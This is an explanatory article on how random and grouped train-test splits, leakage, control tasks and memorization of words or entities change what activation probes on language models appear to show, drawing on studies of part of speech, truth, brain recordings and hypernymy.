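# How train-test splits change what activation probes appear to show

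## What is an activation probe, and what does splitting its data mean?

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, and predicts some property of the text the network is processing, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a statement is true. Researchers use probes to find out what information a network carries at a given point. AI developers also use them as monitors, for instance to flag harmful requests. Both groups rely on the probe's score on test data that were not used to train it. That score depends on what the test data have in common with the training data, which researchers determine when they split their dataset into the two sets.

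### Activations and linear probes

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for each token, called an activation, which is typically a list of several thousand numbers. To build a probe, a researcher runs labelled texts through the model, saves the activation at one layer and one token of each text, and trains a classifier to predict the label from the activation. Training changes only the probe, not the model. Each row of the probe's dataset is one activation and its label.

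Most probes are linear. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation h by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant b. This gives a score s = w·h + b, where w is the list of weights. Scores above a threshold count as "true" and the rest as "false". The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far h lies along it.

There are two common ways to find w. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the training labels as closely as possible. The difference of means computes w directly, as the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, compared the two on Meta's LLaMA-2 models. They note that logistic regression can tilt w away from the direction that encodes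 truth to cancel a second feature that varies in the data, which helps on more data of the same kind. So they gave their difference-of-means probe a similar correction (multiplying by the inverse of the data's covariance matrix) when the test statements came from the training dataset, and dropped it when they came from elsewhere.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to two 2015 papers, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, which trained classifiers on fixed word vectors. Others soon applied it to translation systems and image networks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says it was most popular in 2016–2019. Both surveys warn against reading too much into a high score. A high score shows decodability, meaning that this kind of probe can predict the property from the activations on this test set. It doesn't show whether the network uses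 the information. Belinkov adds that the score depends on the probe's dataset as much as on the probe and the network, and that the effect of that dataset's size and composition was "not well studied". By then some researchers had a check for probes that merely memorise words, called the control task, but it covered only part of the problem.

### Scoring a probe

Accuracy is the share of test rows that the probe classifies correctly at a given threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. Google's *Classification*, a page of its machine-learning course, defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 0 means a perfectly reversed ranking. The two measures can disagree. If two true statements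 score 0.9 and 0.8 and two false ones score 0.7 and 0.6, the AUROC is 1, but with a threshold of 0.5 the probe classifies all four as true and its accuracy is 50%. This happens easily when new data shift every score in the same direction.

Either measure needs test data that the probe was not trained on. *Cross-validation*, a chapter in the manual for the Python library scikit-learn, explains that a model that only repeated the labels it had seen would score perfectly on its training data but predict nothing useful about new data. The simplest remedy is to set aside some of the rows, often 20%, for testing. Cross-validation makes better use of a small dataset. The researcher divides the rows into k parts, called folds, trains on all but one, tests on the one left out, repeats this until each fold has been the test set once, and averages the k scores. The researcher must use only the training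 rows to choose the scaling and the best layer, because otherwise information about the test rows leaks into the probe.

None of this determines which rows go together into a fold.

### Random and grouped splits

Number the rows 1 to n and let T be the training set and S the test set, with no row in both. A random split picks S by chance, whatever the rows have in common. For a grouped split, the researcher first chooses a grouping g, which gives each row i a value g(i), such as the city it mentions. The split is grouped by g if no value of g occurs on both sides:

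{g(i) : i in T} ∩ {g(i) : i in S} = ∅

The thing that g names is the held-out unit. A random split is the limiting case in which every row is its own group.

The choice of split can change the score substantially. Elangovan, He and Verspoor (2021), in *Memorization vs. Generalization*, measured this effect on AIMed, a collection of biomedical texts labelled for interactions between proteins, where one sentence can yield several rows that differ only in which two proteins are marked. They trained three kinds of network with ten random folds, then with folds that kept all rows from a document together. F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall, fell by 13 to 14 points for each network. The strongest, BioBERT, fell from 77.9 to 64.4. These were older networks trained in full, so the figures show how large the effect can be in text data but do not predict its size for a probe.

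In probing work the usual held-out units are, roughly from small to large:

- the token, a single occurrence of a word;
- the word type, a distinct word ("the cat saw the dog" has five tokens and four word types), or the lemma, the dictionary form that covers "run", "runs" and "ran";
- the entity, such as a person, city or company;
- the template, a fixed sentence frame or prompt format that takes different content;
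- the topic, the subject matter of a group of examples;
- the source dataset, a collection that someone built by one procedure. Researchers often train on all source datasets but one, test on that one, and repeat for each, which goes by the name leave-one-dataset-out.

The list is not a single scale from easy to hard, because only some of the units nest. One grouping nests in another if rows that share a value of the first always share a value of the second. Tokens nest in word types, so a split that holds out whole word types also holds out their tokens. Other groupings cross. For example, the same template can hold many cities, and the same city can appear in many templates. A probe can therefore be tested on new cities in templates it was trained on, or on new templates containing cities from the training set, and neither test includes the other. Topics and source datasets often cross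 as well, since one dataset may cover many topics and several datasets may share a topic. Entities nest in topics only if the dataset's builder gave each entity a single topic. Otherwise, Paris can appear under both geography and the Olympic Games.

### An example with 1,200 rows

A small dataset, modelled on the one Marks and Tegmark built, makes this concrete. Take 100 cities. For each, write one true and one false statement from the frame "The city of … is in …", then negate both with "not":

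- The city of Lyon is in France. (true)
- The city of Lyon is in Japan. (false)
- The city of Lyon is not in France. (false)
- The city of Lyon is not in Japan. (true)

That gives 400 rows. Two more topics of the same size cover what 100 Spanish words mean in English and which countries 100 companies have their headquarters in. The full dataset has 1,200 rows about 300 subjects (cities, Spanish words and companies), in six frames, with equal numbers of true and false rows. The subjects are the entities in this dataset, though the countries are entities too.

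Now split the rows at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing. Each test row has three siblings about the same subject. Each sibling lands in the test set with a probability of about 0.2, so the chance that all three do is about 0.2³ = 0.008. With a probability of about 99.2%, then, at least one sibling is in the training set, and on average 2.4 of the three are. Of the 240 test rows, only about two concern a subject that the probe did not meet in training. Other splits of the same data test quite different rows:

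| What the split holds out | Training rows | Test rows | What test rows still share with training rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of rows, at random | 960 | 240 | Topic, frame and, for about 99.2% of them, the subject |
| 60 of the 300 subjects | 960 | 240 | Topic and frame; often the country |
| The three negated frames | 600 | 600 | Topic, subject and country |
| One topic | 800 | 400 | The use of "not"; country names, if the topic is cities or companies |
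| One topic and the negated frames at once | 400 | 200 | At most a country name |

The last split trains on the affirmed statements of two topics and tests on the negated statements of the third. Because it holds out both a topic and negation, it leaves 600 rows unused, namely the negated statements of the first two topics and the affirmed statements of the third.

It is easy to overlook a unit that rows share, such as the country. Holding out Lyon doesn't hold out "France", which also appears in the rows for Marseille. Marks and Tegmark addressed this when they built their data. They drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country occurred in true statements, so that an ending such as "China" would not reveal the label. But when they trained and tested on the same dataset, they split its rows at random. Their city dataset has two rows per city, so for about 80% of test rows,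 the other row about the same city was in the training set.

Researchers still make the mistake of scattering siblings across training and test sets. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), which trains probes to pick out a model's correct answers, reports that several rows came from each source item and that a random split put siblings of test rows into training. This was one of two errors that had inflated earlier results, and splitting by question fixed it. Repeating the random split would not have exposed the problem. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting how stable a probe's results are across random seeds and data splits, which is sound advice, but twenty random splits of the 1,200 rows would all have the same 99.2% overlap and could agree closely with one another.

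### What each split estimates

A random split estimates how well the probe does on more rows from the same mixture, meaning other statements about the same cities, words and companies in the same templates. Splits by subject, template or topic estimate how well it does on new subjects, new wordings or new subject matter. A probe can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026), a review of 257 papers on evaluation in language processing, concludes that the split determines which form of generalization a test measures and that no split is right for every purpose. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) gives the working rule that test rows should relate to the training rows in the same way as the cases in which people will use the classifier. This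 rule determines which split is needed for each claim about a concept.

Statisticians have made the rule exact for some kinds of data. Yuval and Rosset (2025), in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*, consider measurements of the same entities on several days, where each outcome depends on the input x plus an offset u for the entity and an offset v for the day. A model trained on an entity can estimate its u and reuse it. For a new entity it has nothing to reuse and must set u to zero. Yuval and Rosset prove that ordinary cross-validation, with random folds, gives an unbiased estimate if a future case relates to the training data just as the rows relate to one another. If it does not, the estimate is generally off. For squared error, with ŷ as the prediction and y as the outcome, the gap is

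true error − cross-validation error = 2 × [Cov(ŷ, y) in cross-validation − Cov(ŷ, y) on new cases]

where both errors are averages over possible datasets. In cross-validation, predictions and outcomes move together partly because the same u is in both, and for a new entity that part disappears. The result assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the old ones, so it suits new cities better than new topics. It also shows that overlap alone does not fix the size of the error. What matters is how much the shared unit reveals about the label, and in the 1,200 rows a city's name on its own reveals nothing, since each city has two true rows and two false ones.

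### Leakage and distribution shift

Leakage is overlap between training and test data that changes the score for reasons other than the property claimed, so the same split can leak for one claim and not for another. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. They count dependence between training and test samples as leakage unless the scientific claim concerns data with the same dependence. One of their examples is a study that aimed to predict gene mutations in new patients from tissue images, but tested on other images of patients in the training set. The test would have been fair if the aim had been to classify more images of those same patients. Likewise, a random split of the 1,200 rows is a fair test of a claim about more statements on the same 300 subjects,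 but a poor test of a claim about cities in general.

Distribution shift, which Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish from leakage, occurs when a probe is tested on a different kind of data from the data it was trained on. If a probe trained on cities and companies does badly on Spanish words, the evaluation contains no error, and the low score is useful evidence that the probe failed to generalize. When a score drops from a random split to a topic split, the drop may combine the loss of an unfair advantage from leakage with a real change in the task, and the two scores alone don't show how much each contributed.

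*Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) illustrates the difference between leakage and a harder task. It tests models that predict how long lines of code survive before someone deletes them, and scores them by concordance, a relative of AUROC that measures how often a model puts cases in the right order. Concordance was 0.83 with lines split by file, about 0.75 with lines split by commit (the batch of changes that added them), and 0.72 when the model had to predict forward in time, which was its actual purpose. The paper therefore puts the leak at about 0.11, the difference between 0.83 and 0.72. Splitting by repository gave the lowest scores of all, but that tests transfer to projects the model has never seen, so using those scores to measure the leak would have counted a harder task as leakage.

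Shortcuts need separate treatment. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the dataset but isn't the property the probe is claimed to detect, and it can do so even if the training and test rows share no entity. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) describes a collection of web homepages that had both a shortcut and leakage. Balancing the topics removed a shortcut based on topic, but not the leakage between rows from the same snapshot. Conversely, changing the split may not remove a shortcut. If every true statement in a dataset ended in a full stop and no false one did, a probe could use the full stop under any of the splits in the table.

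## How can a probe score well by remembering words?

Most words have one usual part of speech. "Kitchen" is almost always a noun, and "the" is almost always a determiner. If a probe can identify the word from its activation, and that word appeared in the training set, the probe can predict the part of speech from a memorized pairing of word and label, even if the network has computed nothing about grammar. This can raise the test score under a random split, because common words appear in both the training and test sets. The same can happen with any label that depends mostly on the word, such as the gender of a French noun.

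### From an activation to a table of labels

A probe can memorize words this way only if the activations reveal them. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained linear probes to identify a word's lexeme (its base form, so "walk" for "walked") at every layer of 25 language models, from the early BERT to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. On English text, the probes were right 80 to 100% of the time in the early layers and less often in deeper ones. The deeper layers still contain the word, but in a form that is harder to read. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that in decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current chatbots, two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. They also built an algorithm that recovers the exact text from the activations at one layer. Their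 theorem doesn't establish whether a simple probe can find the word, which Li and Subramani measured.

The probe must also store a label for each word, and simple geometry shows how much a linear probe can hold. Take n distinct vectors h₁, …, hₙ of d numbers each, and give each one a label y of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin. The probe reproduces every label if some weights w and constant b satisfy

w·hᵢ + b = yᵢ for every i from 1 to n.

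These are n linear equations in d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and the constant. If n is at most d + 1 and the vectors are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on), the equations have a solution whatever the labels are. A linear probe on activations of 4,096 numbers can therefore fit any set of yes-or-no labels for 4,097 such vectors. Above that number some labellings become impossible, but even with 2(d + 1) vectors, a flat boundary exists for half of all labellings.

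In a static embedding, a word has the same vector wherever it occurs. Further into the network, each occurrence of "kitchen" has its own activation, which depends on the sentence around it. A probe can still score well by remembering words if the activations for each word lie close together, because a boundary that puts most of them on the correct side will usually put a new one there too.

In *The Lazy Encoder*, Bisazza and Tump (2018) studied networks that translate from French, with a vocabulary of 30,000 words and an embedding of 1,000 numbers for each. They attached a dummy label to a random half of the vocabulary, so a probe could learn the label only by remembering which words had it. On new sentences, a linear classifier still predicted the label from the embeddings with 86% accuracy, and a non-linear one with 98%. Guessing would give roughly 50%.

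The geometric guarantee covers only 1,001 of those 30,000 words, but a few words make up most of any text. Under Zipf's law, a common approximation in which a word's frequency is proportional to 1 divided by its rank, the 1,000 most frequent of 30,000 words account for about 69% of tokens. A probe that stored only those words and guessed on the rest would score about 0.69 + 0.31 × 0.5 = 84%, close to the 86% above. This is only a rough model of what the classifier did, but it shows that a probe can score well without storing much of the vocabulary.

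### Seen and unseen words

Let s be the share of test tokens whose word type also occurs in the training set. The probe's accuracy is then a weighted average:

accuracy = s × accuracy on seen words + (1 − s) × accuracy on unseen words

Suppose that s is 0.9 and that the probe is right on 98% of seen words and 60% of unseen ones. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 60 = 94.2%, even though it gets four in ten new words wrong. The overall score exceeds the accuracy on new words by s times the gap between the two accuracies, here 0.9 × 38 = 34.2 points. Because s depends on the corpus and rises with the amount of training text, the same probe can get quite different scores. If s were 0.5, this one would score 79%.

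One remedy is to hold out word types, which sets s to zero. Bisazza and Tump randomly divided the vocabulary into two sets of 15,000 words, took training rows only from the first set and test rows only from the second, and averaged the results over five such divisions. Their probes predicted the gender and number of nouns and adjectives and the tense of verbs. They excluded words that were ambiguous for the feature being predicted. Probes on static embeddings did no better than always choosing the most common label, even for frequent words. Probes on the translation networks' final contextual states did clearly better on all three features. The networks therefore had information about a word's grammar that carried over to new words, but only after they had processed the word in its sentence.

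Leftover memory is unlikely to explain the contextual result, because the gender score depended on the language the network translated into. It was highest for Italian, whose nouns often have the same gender as their French counterparts, and lowest for English, which barely marks gender. When Bisazza and Tump removed gender marking from the Italian side of the translation data and trained a new network, the score fell sharply. The French words and their genders were the same each time, so the difference must have come from the networks.

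The split is less clean for contextual activations than for embeddings, though. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) points out that the held-out words still appear in the training sentences, next to the words the probe is trained on, and that a word's activation carries information about neighbouring words. Removing every sentence that contains a held-out word would avoid this, but doing so for a common word such as "of" would leave a very odd sample of the language.

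### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe could memorize without changing the split. They took English text with 45 part-of-speech tags and assigned each word type a random tag, drawn in proportion to how common the tags were. Every occurrence of the word got the same tag, so "kitchen" might be tagged as a past-tense verb throughout. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help with this control task, so a probe can do well only by identifying the word and memorizing its tag. The formula above gives the best possible score, using 100% accuracy on seen words and chance accuracy on unseen ones. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

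They tested probes on ELMo, a language network from 2018 with two contextual layers. On the first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes look equally good on real tags, but the MLP could also learn a meaningless tag for almost every word. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its score on random tags to 80.6% and barely changed its score on real tags, which was 97.2%. Dropout, a common way to restrain probes by randomly zeroing some of their inputs during training, made no consistent difference.

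Training on fewer sentences also made the part-of-speech probes more selective. Hewitt and Liang took this to mean that a probe needs fewer examples to learn real tags than random ones. Part of the effect probably occurs because a smaller training set contains fewer word types, which lowers s, the upper limit on the control score.

The most striking result concerned the choice of layer. Earlier studies had found the first layer of ELMo better than the second for part of speech, and Hewitt and Liang found the same for accuracy but the opposite for selectivity. Their linear probes gave these figures, where the control score is the difference between the other two:

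| Input to the linear probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network on top of ELMo's word embeddings | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The untrained network had learned nothing from context, yet it came within 0.3 points of the accuracy of ELMo's second layer on real tags. Hewitt and Liang suggested that probes on the first layer and on the untrained network get more help from word identity, which is harder to find in the second layer. If so, the second layer may add more than the small gap in accuracy suggests.

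### What the critics left standing

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea that a probe should be bad at memorizing. They argued that the best probe is the most accurate one, however complex it is. They defined what activations "encode" in terms of information. If every sentence produces different activations, as they assumed for BERT and as Nikolaou and colleagues later proved for decoder-only models, then the activations contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence does. In terms of information, a probe that learns the task is then no different from one that extracts what the network has learned.

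Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, replied with an example. An encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the plain text, but a reader without the key can use only the plain text. Similarly, a network can be useful by making a property easier to read. On this view, a probe measures what a reader of limited ability can extract, and it matters how that reader extracts it. Pimentel and colleagues had also called for a stricter account of "ease of extraction", so the two groups agreed more than their conclusions suggest.

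Pimentel and colleagues also objected that the control task is unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag. The ideal solution is therefore a lookup table that returns the tag seen in training or, for a new word, the most common tag. They asked why a probe should lose credit for being good at this, since people also have to memorize words when they learn a language. A high control score shows how much a probe can memorize, but it is little evidence of how much the probe memorized when it was trained on real tags. An MLP that can store random tags may still learn a general rule if the data follow one.

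Control accuracy also seems to depend on the model being probed, not just on the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, ran a control task on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and on a copy with random weights. If control accuracy measured only the probe, the two scores should have matched. Instead, accuracy fell from 69.6% on the trained model to 45.7% on the random one with an MLP probe, and from 48.8% to 35.8% with a linear probe. Their own method, which tunes a prompt so that the model itself outputs the tag, fell from 74.5% to 7.7%. Prompting was the least selective of the three methods according to the control task, but it extracted almost nothing from the random network when tested on real tags, which suggests that it learned the least by itself.

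This counts against reading selectivity as a property of the probe. It is a weaker objection to the comparison of ELMo's layers, which used the same kind of probe for every layer and relied on the fact that some activations make words easier to recognize than others. If a probe does nearly as well on random tags as on real ones, its score on the real ones is still weak evidence of any abstraction. But selectivity is not a corrected accuracy, so a selectivity of 26 points does not mean that the other 71 points of accuracy came from memory.

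Conditional probing answers the question about layers more directly. Hewitt and colleagues trained one probe on a word's static embedding alone and another on the embedding joined to the activation, then subtracted the first probe's score from the second's. Both probes have the word's identity, so the difference reflects what the activation adds to it. In an ordinary comparison with the embedding, ELMo's first layer scored 0.20 bits of information about part of speech and its second layer scored 0.16. In the conditional test, they scored 0.22 and 0.20. The first layer's lead halved, but the order of the layers did not reverse as selectivity had suggested it would.

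Pimentel and colleagues also found that a word's identity provides much of the information a probe needs. They compared BERT with fastText, a set of static embeddings, in eleven languages. BERT gave more information about part of speech in only five of them, and always less than 9% more. For dependency labels, which describe a word's grammatical role in its sentence and so depend more on context, BERT gave more information in every language, but at most 12% more. They concluded that part of speech is a poor test of what a contextual model has learned, because the word alone so often determines it.

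Researchers still use control tasks. Li and Subramani found a selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection, such as plural or past tense, across their models, and almost zero for the lexeme. The lexeme result is unsurprising, because a word's form nearly always determines its lexeme, so the real task is a lookup, like the control task. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, tested seven models on part of speech in six languages. Selectivity was positive at all layers for every language except Igbo, and higher in the deeper layers than in early ones. They take this as confirmation that the scores reflect the models' knowledge and not memorization by the probe. That conclusion is too strong, because a probe that memorized the common words and generalized a little would also have positive selectivity.

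Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, generalizes the comparison with a baseline. Each probe score is read against a floor, which is what some chosen simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input could predict:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg used the input text alone to set a floor for four influential claims about whether language models represent the locations of places, the state of an Othello board, the truth of a statement, and a user's demographic groups. Some of the claims held up, but the text largely explained others. Probe scores also depend on the ceiling, the highest score the data allows. In one experiment, on small transformers trained to combine the results of several studies, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on a new kind of data because that data contained less to find. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47,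 and the share the probe recovered was 78% before and 82% after.

### How much do probes actually memorize?

A similar problem affects the obvious way to measure memorization, which is to compare a probe's accuracy on test words that occurred in training with its accuracy on those that did not. The unseen words are mostly rare, and rare words may be harder for other reasons. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* describes a fairer comparison:

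1. Divide the training sentences at random into two halves, and train the probe on the first half only.
2. Call a word "seen" if it occurs in the first half but not in the second, and "unseen" if it occurs in the second but not in the first.
3. Ignore words that occur in both halves, and compare the probe's accuracy on the seen and unseen words in a separate test set.

Each word falls into one half or the other at random, so the two halves are alike in frequency and everything else. Any consistent difference in accuracy must come from whether the word was in the probe's training data.

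The researchers, at Charles University in Prague, applied this to part of speech in a Czech-to-English translation network, repeating each experiment ten times. For static embeddings, the gap between seen and unseen words ranged from 24 points with 50 training sentences to 4 with the full training set. For contextual states, it never exceeded 5 points, and it disappeared only with a linear probe and the most training data.

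In control tasks, more training text lets a probe memorize more random tags, but here it made the probes rely less on memory for real ones. A possible explanation is that fifty sentences contain only a few hundred distinct words, probably few enough for a linear probe to fit almost any labels without finding a general rule. With tens of thousands of sentences, there are too many words to store separately, and a direction that separates nouns from verbs in general fits the data better. Random tags have no such direction, regardless of how much text there is.

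The researchers acknowledge that their method relies on rare words and leaves out the most frequent ones. A word that occurs in k training sentences has only about a (1/2)ᵏ chance of being "seen", and the same chance of being "unseen". For a word in ten sentences, that is about 1 in 1,000. The researchers argue that rare words are the best place to look for abstraction, because a network can treat "of" as a special case but can't do the same for every rare noun. Still, the 5 points for contextual states describe rare words in one translation network and one task. They don't show how large the effect could be for a probe with a few hundred training examples, or for a label that the network does not represent at all, such as Bisazza and Tump's dummy label, which the probe could predict only by remembering words.

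### Tokens from the same passage

When a dataset contains many tokens or sentences from one text, those rows share much of their context as well as words. This is because each activation in a decoder-only model depends on all the tokens before it. Whether this inflates a probe's score depends on the label. Part of speech changes from word to word, so knowing the passage helps little in predicting it. But if every token of a passage has the same label, such as "harmful" or "about sport", a probe can predict the label just by recognizing the passage.

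The clearest measurements come from neuroscience, where researchers predict brain recordings from a language model's activations. This resembles probing, with a brain signal in place of the label. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed three datasets from an influential study that compared 43 models with the brain. In the main dataset, people read passages of three or four sentences, and a scanner recorded their brain activity after each sentence. Earlier studies had shuffled the sentences before splitting them, so sentences from the same passage were in both training and test data. The scanner's signal changes slowly, so recordings from neighbouring sentences are similar regardless of their content.

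To see how much this mattered, Feghhi and colleagues built a set of features that contained no information about language. Each sentence got a vector similar to those of nearby sentences in the same passage and unrelated to those of sentences in other passages. With shuffled splits, these features predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2. They also accounted for 82% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 63% in the other.

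The split also changed which layers of GPT2-XL best predicted brain activity. With shuffled sentences, the early and late layers did best and the middle layers worst. When Feghhi and colleagues kept each passage entirely in the training set or the test set, the middle layers did best. Across layers, the correlation between scores from the two splits was −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other. Relying on the shuffled scores would therefore have led to nearly the opposite conclusion about which layers most resemble the brain.

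The effect was smaller for recordings from electrodes on the brain, perhaps because those signals change faster. For these recordings, the two splits ranked the layers fairly similarly (a correlation of 0.62). The effect was very large for scans of people listening to stories. With shuffled splits, the language-free features explained over 100 times as much variance as GPT2-XL. When whole stories were held out, GPT2-XL did no better than chance.

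*LITcoder* (2025), a software library for such studies, reproduces the problem on two more sets of brain scans. Shuffled folds scored substantially higher than folds made of unbroken stretches of time. Dropping the samples at the edges of each stretch lowered scores a little further, because the last training sample and the first test sample are also neighbours. More recent work uses unbroken stretches from the start, including *Mapping Whisper Representations to Human ECoG Responses with Interpretable Time-Resolved Neural Encoding* (2026), which relates a speech-recognition model to electrode recordings.

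Even when whole passages are held out for testing, their words can still appear in the training passages. After Feghhi and colleagues corrected the split in their main dataset, they tried to explain what GPT2-XL still predicted. Three simple features (sentence length, position in the passage and static word embeddings) accounted for 81% of it in one experiment and 90% in the other.

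## What changes when whole entities or word pairs are held out?

Many properties that researchers probe for belong to a pair of words or a real-world entity, unlike part of speech, which belongs to a single word. For example, whether "animal" is a broader term for "cat" depends on both words, and the latitude of Accra is a property of a city. Training and test examples for such properties can share one word of a pair, the person a question is about, or the country a city is in.

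### Ignoring half of the pair

Hypernymy is the relation between a word and a broader term for it, and the broader terms recur in any dataset of such pairs. If "animal" is the second word in hundreds of pairs and most of those pairs are true, a classifier can label every pair ending in "animal" as true without using the first word. Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015) named this lexical memorization in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*

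They studied five datasets of word pairs (x, y), labelled for whether x implies y in a broad sense, and trained classifiers on static word vectors. To measure pure memorization, they also trained a classifier whose only input was the identity of y. They then repeated the tests with no shared words: they divided the vocabulary into training words and test words and kept only the pairs with both words on the same side. The F1 scores, here on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

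| Dataset | Random split, identity of y only | Random split, word vectors added | No shared words, best classifier | No shared words, vector of y only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kotlerman | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| BLESS | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Baroni | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Turney | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Levy | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

On BLESS, using word vectors gave no improvement over memorizing a list of second words, and the best score fell by almost 30 points when the test words had not appeared in training. On the other datasets, it fell by only 3 to 5 points, and some of that drop may come from having less training data, since the stricter split discarded about half of each dataset.

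The last column shows a more troubling result. Even with new words, a classifier that ignored x came within 5 points of the best one on four of the five datasets. Holding out the words kept classifiers from relying on a memorized list of category words, but they could still recognize new ones. Category words tend to occur in phrases like "animals such as", so their vectors have features in common. Levy and colleagues checked this by pairing words from true test pairs with the wrong partners, such as "banana" with "animal". The classifiers accepted these mismatched pairs about 94% as often as the true ones.

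For some classifiers, no split could have helped. A linear classifier on the two vectors placed side by side computes a score s(x, y) = u·x + v·y + b, which is one number for x plus one number for y. It follows that

s(cat, animal) + s(sofa, furniture) = s(cat, furniture) + s(sofa, animal)

Accepting both true pairs and rejecting both false ones would require the left side to be more than twice the threshold and the right side to be less than that, which is impossible. The score needs a term that multiplies x by y. When Levy and colleagues tried classifiers with such a term, the ratio fell from 0.94 to 0.62, but F1 improved only slightly.

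### New words and seen categories in BERT

In *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*, Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020) ran a similar test on BERT's activations, placing each word in a sentence from Wikipedia. They made the false pairs harder by choosing a wrong broader term from the same general class, so "skyscraper" might be paired with "vehicle" but not with "flower". Their probe had a hidden layer and received the two activations, their difference and their element-wise product, so it could compare the words.

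When the narrower terms were new but the broader terms had appeared in training, the probe was right 92.8% of the time. When both were new, it was right 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe that received only the broader term scored 48.4% and 47.5% in these two cases, so the shortcut that Levy and colleagues found can't explain the 92.8%.

A likelier explanation is that the probe learned a separate test for each broader term, such as whether something is a bird. A new word like "robin" passes because its activation resembles those of other birds. That resemblance is information about robins, but it isn't a general relation that also works for a new category. Ravichander and colleagues concluded that BERT has no systematic representation of hypernymy that such a probe can find. Their data can't fully support this, because they drew the pairs from a list with only nine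 broader terms. With some of the nine held out, a probe has few categories to learn the general relation from.

### The cost of splitting pairs

Holding out only the narrower terms keeps every pair, since each pair can be placed in training or test according to its narrower term, but holding out both words loses some pairs. Suppose a researcher assigns a share p of the vocabulary to training at random. The chance that both words in a pair are training words is p², and the chance that both are test words is (1 − p)². The remaining pairs, a share of 2p(1 − p), have one word of each kind and can't be used in either set.

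| Vocabulary assigned to training | Pairs for training | Pairs for testing | Pairs left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 75% | 56.25% | 6.25% | 37.5% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| 90% | 81% | 1% | 18% |

If each word is assigned to training with probability p = 0.8, and a pair is used only when both its words fall on the same side of the split, 10,000 pairs yield on average 6,400 for training and 400 for testing. The actual shares can be quite different if one word occurs in hundreds of pairs, because its assignment moves all of them at once. For facts that link three entities, only 0.8% are available for testing on average at the same p. The pairs left out of both sets can be used as a separate test in which one word is new and the other is not.

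Cross-validation recovers some of the loss. The researcher divides the vocabulary into k groups and tests on the pairs within each group in turn. This tests a pair only if both its words fall into the same group, which happens with probability 1/k, so one round with four groups tests about a quarter of the pairs. Further rounds with new random groups test more of them. After ten rounds, the chance that a given pair has been tested at least once is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%.

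Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) used this design with four groups and ten rounds in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*. They grouped nouns by lemma and covered six relations plus a class of unrelated pairs. They also removed overlaps that a split by word would miss. For instance, they trained on direct pairs such as robin–bird and bird–animal but not on robin–animal, to test whether the probe could infer the indirect relation.

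Their probe computes a score for each relation r as wᵀWᵣv, where w and v are the two words' activations and Wᵣ is a table of weights. Every term multiplies a number from one word's activation by a number from the other's, so the limit on additive scores doesn't apply. The researchers subtracted the F1 score of the same kind of probe trained on random vectors from each F1 score. For Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was 0.25 for broader terms, 0.27 for wholes (as a body is to a leg), 0.15 for opposites and 0.10 for synonyms. Unrelated pairs were easier to pick out, at 0.46. The researchers also tested the probe with the words swapped, and it classified both orders correctly for only about 25% of the pairs with a broader term.

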